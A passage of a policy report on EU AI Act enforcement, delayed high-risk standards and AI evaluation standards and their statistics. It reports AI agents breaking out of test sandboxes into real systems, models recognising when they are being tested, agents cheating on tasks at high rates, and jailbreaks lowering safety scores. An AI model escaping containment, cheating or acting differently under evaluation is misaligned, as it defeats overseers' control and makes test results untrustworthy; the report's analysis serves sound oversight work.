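Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the code harmful to innovation and the copyright rules an overreach. No large Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

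xAI's choice is informative because the company had one of the weaker records on safety. If the safety chapter had been the most expensive part of the code, xAI would have had good reason to reject it and sign the rest. It may have found the chapter acceptable because companies set their own tiers. Still, the chapter requires companies to do things that some had avoided. Mistral, for example, was late with the safety framework it had promised in Seoul. As a signatory, it has to write one for any model with systemic risk and show it to the AI Office.

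A company that refuses to sign also gains less than it would under a purely voluntary standard. Meta still has to assess and reduce systemic risks if it sells such a model in the EU, and must find its own way to prove that it has. Signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty in return for following a text they did not fully control. This probably explains why adoption was high even though the code was more demanding than most companies' own frameworks.

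### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could engage with companies only informally. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* explains. Further rules took effect on 10 August. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), they cover how companies must give the Commission access to their models, how it chooses independent experts, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also describes a secure channel for whistleblowers.

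Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion, far more than under SB 53.

The office has few people for this work. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 employees worked on AI safety before the new powers took effect. The experts who led the drafting had recommended 100. If 5 to 15 companies each update one report every six months, the office will receive 10 to 30 updates a year, plus reports on new models. Forty people could read that many documents, but repeating the most important evaluations would take far more work.

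The first serious case came from the summer's break-ins by AI agents. In October the AI Office sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office considered them insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the office's requests to developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models can't break out of.

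*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. The Commission would confirm only that it had sent the companies requests and was assessing their replies. It has not found that either company broke the law.

### Whether the law covers a test that goes wrong

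The companies may have a strong legal defence. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market. Both sets of incidents happened during tests, so some lawyers think they fall outside the Act.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) points out that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test. The agents affected real systems, but the Act defines real-world testing as a trial meant to gather data about a system in its intended use. A company that believed its model was in a simulation was not deliberately running such a trial. If the exemption depends on intent, a company that contained its model carelessly could be better protected than one that openly planned a real-world trial.

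The Commission could instead argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. The Act requires companies to deal with risks from a model's development as well as its sale. This argument would be easier to make if the model was already on the market at the time of the test. For an unreleased model, the Commission would have to explain why a duty to manage development risks applies to an activity that another part of the Act exempts.

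The code is clearer than the Act on this point. Signatories accept that they should manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release. Their security measures should include sandboxes, closed environments that isolate a model from other systems. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code. But the Commission can fine a company only for breaching the Act, and a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to conduct that legislators excluded.

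The code gives officials specific things to check. They can ask for the company's framework, the Model Report, the evaluators' reports and the date the company learned of a breach. They can compare the containment measures in those documents with what the company used. But the office had to ask basic questions about containment, which suggests the reports it already had were not detailed enough. Documents alone might not have revealed the configuration mistake behind Anthropic's incidents either. To find such a mistake, an inspector would have to try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox.

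### Standards that missed their deadline

High-risk systems have a different problem, because the EU passed the law before the standards were ready. The Act treats AI as high-risk when companies or authorities use it for certain sensitive decisions, such as hiring, lending, marking exams and policing, or when it is a safety component in products such as toys and lifts. Providers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow human oversight and ensure appropriate accuracy and security.

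In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for these duties by the end of April 2025. Legislators had not yet agreed on the Act, so the committee began work on requirements that later changed. Existing international standards were of limited use. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, helps an organisation manage its own objectives and risks, whereas the Act is meant to protect the people a system affects. Standards committees also work by consensus, and national bodies comment and vote on each draft.

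The committee missed the deadline. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, including small drafting groups and permission to skip a final vote, so that the main standards would be ready by the end of 2026. The first draft to reach public consultation, on quality management, did so that same month. Companies that follow it have to assign responsibilities, document their design and testing, and keep records. Other drafts cover subjects such as risk management, data, bias, accuracy and cybersecurity.

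The drafts consist mostly of procedures and measurement methods, with few numerical limits on harm. They must cover both exam-marking software and systems that assess loans, and no single error rate would suit both. Suppose one hiring tool wrongly rejects 2% of qualified applicants and another wrongly rejects 15%. A standard could require both companies to measure that rate in the same way and report it to their customers. Customers could then compare the tools, which would be a real improvement, but the standard would not settle whether 15% is too high.

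The delay also affects who checks a system. Most providers of AI for sensitive decisions can assess their own products. Providers of systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features can do this only if they follow harmonised standards in full. Otherwise an independent body must examine the system. Without the standards, these providers would all need outside examiners, who would have no agreed standard to apply.

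In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. The duties would have begun some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, and agreed on them in May 2026:

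| High-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring and lending | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as toys and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Fixed dates were probably the better choice. Under the Commission's proposal, companies with experts on the standards committee could have postponed their own legal duties by slowing its work, at least until the final deadline. But the new dates do not guarantee that the standards will be ready. The postponement will also leave more systems exempt, because most of those already on the market when the duties begin do not have to comply until their makers change the design significantly. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for years.

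### Why the standards were late

One explanation is that definite standards take too long to develop for a technology that changes this quickly. Even on the revised timetable, the main standards would arrive more than three and a half years after the Commission's request. AI agents had become far more capable in that time, and a test written for the systems of 2023 might have missed the newer agents' most important failures.

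However, the drafts contain few of the precise limits that should take longest to write, and the committee needed years to agree mainly on procedures. The code of practice also weakens this explanation. The experts who led its safety chapter finished in nine months, despite several rounds of consultation with companies and campaigners, and still included definite deadlines and a detailed description of an attacker. Their task was easier in some respects, since they wrote for perhaps 15 companies rather than whole industries and could let each company set its own acceptable level of risk. But they could also settle disputes themselves, without needing a consensus among national standards bodies.

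The other explanation is that the Act left too much for the committees to decide. Engineers can measure how many qualified applicants a hiring tool wrongly rejects, or how much its error rates differ between men and women, but the acceptable limits are partly a political question, and engineers have no special authority to choose them. The committee's membership made it harder to justify leaving that choice to its members. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, reported in January 2025 that more than half of them worked for companies or consultancies. Their expertise was useful, but many of their employers would have to pay to meet strict limits.

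This second explanation accounts for more of the evidence, including the lack of limits in the drafts. But broad legal duties can still produce precise standards. The American car safety law of 1966 was also broad, but NHTSA had the power to turn it into crash tests with numerical limits. The Commission had a similar option, because the Act allows it to write "common specifications" that carry the same presumption of conformity if the standards bodies fail to deliver. The Commission proposed a postponement, though it could have started with specifications for a single use, such as hiring, where errors are fairly easy to count.

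## Standards for testing AI models

A laboratory can ask an AI model thousands of questions in an afternoon and count the wrong or dangerous answers. If another laboratory uses the same version of the model with the same questions, settings and scoring, it should get nearly the same count. This makes some properties of a model easier to check than a ship's discharges at sea. It is much harder to find out how a model will behave in untested situations, or how much harm will follow once millions of people use it.

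Several voluntary standards cover parts of this problem. ISO/IEC 42001 covers a company's procedures. NIST's guidance, the STREAM reporting standard and the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 cover how people run and report tests. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, and AIUC-1, from an insurance start-up, come closest to requiring a particular result.

| Standard | What it fixes | Who checks | Who uses it | Status in late 2026 |
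|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's procedures for managing AI | Accredited certification bodies | Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, among others | In force since December 2023 |
| NIST AI 800-2 | How to run and report automated tests | Nobody | Any tester who chooses to; a network of governments builds on it | Draft of January 2026 |
| STREAM | What a report on chemical and biological tests should contain | Any reader, with a scoring guide | Any developer that chooses to | Version 1, August 2025 |
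| AEF-1 | The conditions under which outside testers work | The testers themselves | SecureBio and other forum members | In use |
| AILuminate | The share of unsafe answers to a set of prompts | MLCommons | Developers of chatbots | In use since December 2024 |
| AIUC-1 | Safeguards for AI agents, with repeated tests | Accredited auditors and outside testers | Sellers of agents, such as ElevenLabs and UiPath | In use since 2025, with regular revisions |

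### Company procedures

To obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a company must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess how its systems could affect people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must justify any that it leaves out. One control requires the company to document how it will verify that a system works and what criteria it will use.

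An auditor can confirm that the tests and criteria exist, but a company that accepts 90% accuracy and one that requires 99% could both be certified. Studies of older management-system standards found mixed effects on safety, and there is no comparable study of this one.

Anthropic obtained its certificate in January 2025 from Schellman, the audit firm that Desai runs. Certificates last three years, so this one should still have been valid in 2026, when a configuration mistake let Claude models break into real systems during cyber tests. A certified company can evidently still run an unsafe test, though one mistake doesn't prove that certification is useless.

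### How to run a test

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces the January 2026 draft of AI 800-2, which covers tests that software runs and scores. The draft explains how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. NIST asked for comments by the end of March, and an international document still cited the draft in July.

*Best Practice* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union. It advises outside testers to define the ability they want to measure before they choose a benchmark. It also advises them to check whether the benchmark has become so easy that it no longer separates the best models from one another, and whether models could have seen the questions in training. If software scores the answers, testers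 should compare its scores with human judgements on a sample.

Some of this advice involves a trade-off between repeatability and validity. Testers should score every model by the same rules, but a prompt that works well for one model may work badly for another. So a tester who wants to find out the most a model can do may have to adapt the prompts to it, and another tester might adapt them differently. The network therefore advises testers to record every change and its effect.

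The guidance does not cover attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, or the interpretation of results. It can help two laboratories agree that a model scored 62% on a biology test, but not decide whether a company should release that model.

NIST is also drafting guidance on other kinds of test. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft that would help organisations build their own assessments instead of using the same tests as everyone else. A hospital could then test what matters to its patients, but its results would be harder to compare with another hospital's. NIST followed in November with *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. Uplift is how much more a model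 helps people than the tools they already have, such as internet search. Measuring it provides more information about misuse than a quiz does, but it usually requires human volunteers and takes much longer.

### How to report a test

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) is a 28-item checklist of what a developer should publish about its chemical and biological benchmark tests. A report should state, for example, how many questions the test had, which version of the model took it, which safeguards were active, how human experts scored, and what result would have shown that the model had a dangerous ability. STREAM applies only to the quality of the report, so a complete report of a poor test could still get full marks.

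STREAM allows a developer's public report to omit details that could help an attacker, provided the developer shows them to an independent body, which then vouches for them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* similarly proposes that developers running biological tests publish their results from public benchmarks, share detailed threat models only within trusted networks and keep specific weaknesses private.

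Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, at least one report fully met each of eight and partly met each of another eight. No report met the remaining seven. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the scores measure how much developers disclosed without it rather than its adoption.

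The missing details can change what a result appears to mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a version of a virology test that asked for one correct answer to each question. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later asked the models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version did not show this improvement in a potentially dangerous skill. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini appeared to beat the experts on three of six tests and come close on the others.

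Applying the checklist still takes judgement. Two analysts scored most of the tests separately, then all three authors discussed the disagreements and settled a few by majority vote. Readers would probably agree on whether a report gives the number of questions, but could disagree on whether it describes the prompts in "sufficient detail".

AEF-1 covers the independence of outside testers. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, says it follows it by asking for versions of a model without safeguards, accepting no payment that depends on the result, and controlling its own analysis. Developers can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information from its findings, but not to remove unfavourable results. If SecureBio had too little access to reach a firm conclusion, its public report must disclose this.

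These rules are much more specific than the White House accord's, and readers can use them to judge a particular report. For instance, SecureBio disclosed that it had eight days with unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and that OpenAI had turned off the biological content filters. The models beat every human expert's score on SecureBio's knowledge tests, but the results on longer practical tasks were less conclusive. However, SecureBio's compliance with AEF-1 is self-declared, and the standard cannot force a developer to grant access.

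### Standards with a result to reach

AILuminate tests chatbots with prompts in 12 areas, including violent crime, self-harm and weapons. MLCommons wrote 24,000 prompts, published half for practice and kept half secret for the official test. Other AI models judge whether each answer breaks the rules. The top grade, Excellent, requires unsafe answers to fewer than 0.1% of prompts, and no system earned it in the first results. The lower grades depend on how a system compares with a reference built from small open models. A system is Good if its rate of unsafe answers is 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference rate.

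The 0.1% limit is a definite pass mark, but it works only if the AI judges are very accurate. With 12,000 prompts, a system must give fewer than 12 unsafe answers to pass. If the judges wrongly flagged only 0.2% of safe answers, they would count about 24 violations against a system that had made none. The lower grades are a weaker measure of absolute safety, since a system can be rated Good simply because the reference is poor.

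AIUC-1 is a standard for companies that sell AI agents. An auditor checks their safeguards, and at least every three months outside testers must try to make the agent give harmful answers, invent facts or misuse its tools. A certificate lasts a year. Repeated testing suits products that change every few weeks, whereas a Common Criteria certificate could apply to a version that should no longer be in use. But AIUC-1 sets no single failure rate for all agents, and each company defines which outputs count as harmful in its own product, so certification guarantees regular testing more than any particular result.

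The company that wrote AIUC-1 also arranges insurance for certified agents. Expensive accidents caused by those agents would hurt its insurance business, so it has a reason to keep the standard demanding. It also gains when more companies sign up. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) argues that insurers should use test scores when setting prices, because AI changes too fast for past claims to predict future losses. Trout works for the company that wrote AIUC-1, although the report's many co-authors include people from large insurers, universities and AI developers.

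### What a pass mark can prove

Suppose a standard allows a chatbot to give dangerous medical advice in at most 1% of conversations. A laboratory tests n independent conversations and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The laboratory can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make this chance smaller than 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So 300 conversations without a failure are enough to show a rate of at most about 1%, and 3,000 are enough for 0.1%. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the laboratory needs roughly 470 conversations to show 1%.

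A strict pass mark also rejects some good models. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of what the standard allows, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 trials. Letting companies retake the test would help good models pass, but it would also help bad ones. A chatbot that fails 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If its developer can take the test ten times and report the best result, that chance rises to about 40%. A standard with a pass mark must therefore require companies to disclose every attempt.

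The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. If a laboratory asks 30 questions in ten wordings each, and the model either passes or fails all ten wordings of each question, the laboratory has run only 30 independent trials. The limit is then about 10% instead of 1%. NIST has published statistical methods for part of this problem and tried them on 22 models and three benchmarks. The methods estimate how a model would do on the wider range of questions that a benchmark samples, and how uncertain that estimate is.

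Failures in actual use may not be independent either. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. One defect could therefore cause accidents at thousands of businesses on the same day, which would be far worse than the same number of accidents spread over a year.

### Users and attackers outside the test

The limit of 3/n applies only to the kinds of situation tested. Suppose a chatbot passes 3,000 trials in English, which supports a failure rate below 0.1%. If a fifth of its users write in another language, and it fails 2% of the time in that language, its overall failure rate is at least 0.4%. Another 3,000 trials in English would make the laboratory more confident without revealing the problem.

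*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a study, co-authored by Perl, in which minor changes to the wording of harmful requests made leading models switch between refusing and complying 5 to 20% of the time.

Attackers cause a larger problem because they search for failures. If 0.1% of attempts to get around a model's safeguards succeed, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then share the prompt that worked. In 2025 MLCommons tested 39 text models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, and the models' safety scores fell by about 20 percentage points on average.

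A standard can require skilled people to attack the model, but the result depends on who they are and how long they try. If five experts find nothing in a week, that is useful evidence about similar attackers, but it doesn't measure a failure rate. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that a group of specialists ranked standards for top-level attack testing as the second most cost-effective priority in AI security. This suggests that such standards still need a lot of work, although several of the paper's authors own or work for companies that would profit from them.

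### A proposal for numerical certificates

Levy and Perl want regulators to certify AI systems against a numerical limit on their failure rate. A public authority would set the limit and the range of conditions in which the system must work. The developer would have to show, by testing samples, that the system's failure rate under those conditions was below the limit. An independent tester could repeat the procedure without seeing the inside of the model, and the developer would need a new certificate after any major update.

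The proposal's best feature is that it separates a political decision from a technical one. Levy and Perl compare the acceptable failure rate to a speed limit, which reflects how much danger a society will accept in return for mobility. European standards committees have struggled partly because the AI Act left them to make both kinds of decision.

One example is a system that automatically brakes a car for pedestrians. The tester starts with pictures in which the system correctly recognises a pedestrian and makes many altered copies of each, adding glare, scratches on the lens or electronic noise. For each copy, the tester records the system's confidence in the wrong answer it rates most likely. If these values follow a bell curve, the tester can use the curve to estimate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did so in the sample. The tester then averages the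 results for all the pictures and adds a margin for error.

Levy and Perl take their limit of one failure in a billion hours from aviation. They calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for the error in an average. A margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures, which would take more than 70,000 years to test at a million pictures a second. For a margin of 1%, about 23,000 pictures are enough. The method could therefore support modest limits, but it cannot give a braking system the certainty required in aviation.

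Experiments on the method also support only modest limits. On a network with 300 artificial neurons, small enough for an exact calculation, its estimates were within 1% of the true value. An error of 1% is very small if the limit is 5%, but it is ten million times larger than a limit of one in a billion.

The certificate would also leave out important dangers. Levy and Perl acknowledge that it would not cover deliberate attacks or conditions outside the chosen range. It would also exclude pedestrians whom the system misses in perfect conditions, because the tester uses only pictures that the system already classifies correctly. For language models, random typing errors often violate the method's assumption of a bell curve. In one experiment the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth, but the method cannot guarantee its result without that assumption. The braking example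 is a proof of concept, and no deployed system has received a certificate.

### Tests that wear out

A fixed test can lose its validity even if nobody cheats. In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that human reviewers had checked. It became one of the main measures of coding ability, but OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that the tests for at least 59% of them rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the full set, so a model that wrote only correct code could have scored as low as 84%. Models had also seen some of the problems in training, as Epoch AI notes in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026).

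If a regulator had set a pass mark of 90% in 2024, it might have favored models that had memorized the expected answers over models that could program. Human reviewers had already checked the test set once, so more careful checking at the start would not necessarily have prevented this.

Keeping test questions secret helps prevent models from memorising the answers. In July 2026 NIST started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The programme will begin with models that handle both images and text (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). However, secrecy makes a test harder for the public to check, and someone has to keep writing new questions.

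Keeping questions secret does not stop a model from recognising a test. AI models have learned to do this without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen had to write software to recognise emissions tests. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources and asked which came from tests. Given one test and one real conversation, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group.

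In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being tested in about 13% of conversations in an automated audit. In April 2026 Anthropic estimated, partly from the model's internal activity, that Claude Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29% of conversations in a set of behavioural tests. The methods differ, so the two figures do not show a trend. When Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without much more work.

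### Large differences between models

Common tests can still reveal large differences. In early December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which shows how often AI agents cheated on tasks in 25 scenarios:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
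| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A company that needs an agent to work unsupervised has good reason to avoid the two models at the bottom, even if they would cheat less often in the company's own use. Google made both the third model and the last one, and their cheating rates differ by almost 55 percentage points. A buyer could not have learned of this difference from a certificate for Google's procedures.

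The small differences at the top are less informative. The tests covered only 25 scenarios, however many times Gray Swan ran them. By the 3/n rule, a model that cheated in none of them might still cheat in up to about 12% of similar scenarios. A model could also score well partly because it recognised the tests. That is a weaker reason to doubt the high cheating rates, since a model that suspects it is being tested normally has a reason to behave better.

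### Reporting first or pass marks first

McCaslin and colleagues argue for standard reports because the science of testing is still developing. Medicine adopted common rules for reporting clinical trials, which made it easier for other researchers to find mistakes and repeat the work. If developers publish their methods, outsiders can learn which tests predict real danger. A pass mark chosen too early could force everyone to keep using a test like SWE-bench Verified after it had stopped working. Reports are also easier for companies to accept than pass marks, because an embarrassing result does not automatically stop a release.

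Critics can reply that a developer could meet every item in STREAM, report that its model gives very effective help with biological weapons, and still release it. Reporting protects the public only if someone acts on the report. They can also argue that if regulators wait until the science is settled, they may wait for years while models become more dangerous.

Even the content of reports is unsettled. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a July 2026 meeting of NIST's international partners in Seoul, and lists among the open questions how flexible report templates should be and what testers should share about dangerous abilities. In the same month, NIST published draft templates for public documents about AI systems. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang,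 2026) reports that the White House completed its voluntary testing framework in August but kept it confidential.

The case for reporting first is stronger for broad dangers such as help with biological weapons, where experts still disagree about which tests matter, than for failures that are easy to recognise. For example, a regulator could already require that an agent never delete a customer's files without permission in 3,000 varied trials, and replace the trials every few months. This would keep the worst products off the market at a modest cost, though it would not prove that the agent was safe.

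Before testing for the broader dangers, a developer could write down which result would make it delay a release or add safeguards. The developer would still choose the limit but could not change it after seeing the score. If a large developer put that commitment in its safety framework, SB 53 would make it binding until the next revision. Insurers could add pressure by charging more to cover agents with poor scores, though only for the kinds of damage they insure.

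There is no public evidence that any of the six standards in this section has changed a decision to release a model or reduced harm. Anthropic's tests before the release of Claude Opus 4 contributed to its decision to add stronger safeguards, but the company's own framework required that response. Companies that test under AIUC-1 may well have fixed faults before customers encountered them, but nobody has compared their accident rates with those of similar companies. Most of the standards are less than two years old, and developers rarely announce that they have delayed a model because of a bad result. The clearest evidence would be a developer publishing a limit and then holding back a model that failed to meet it. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined stated concretely what result would have overturned its conclusions.
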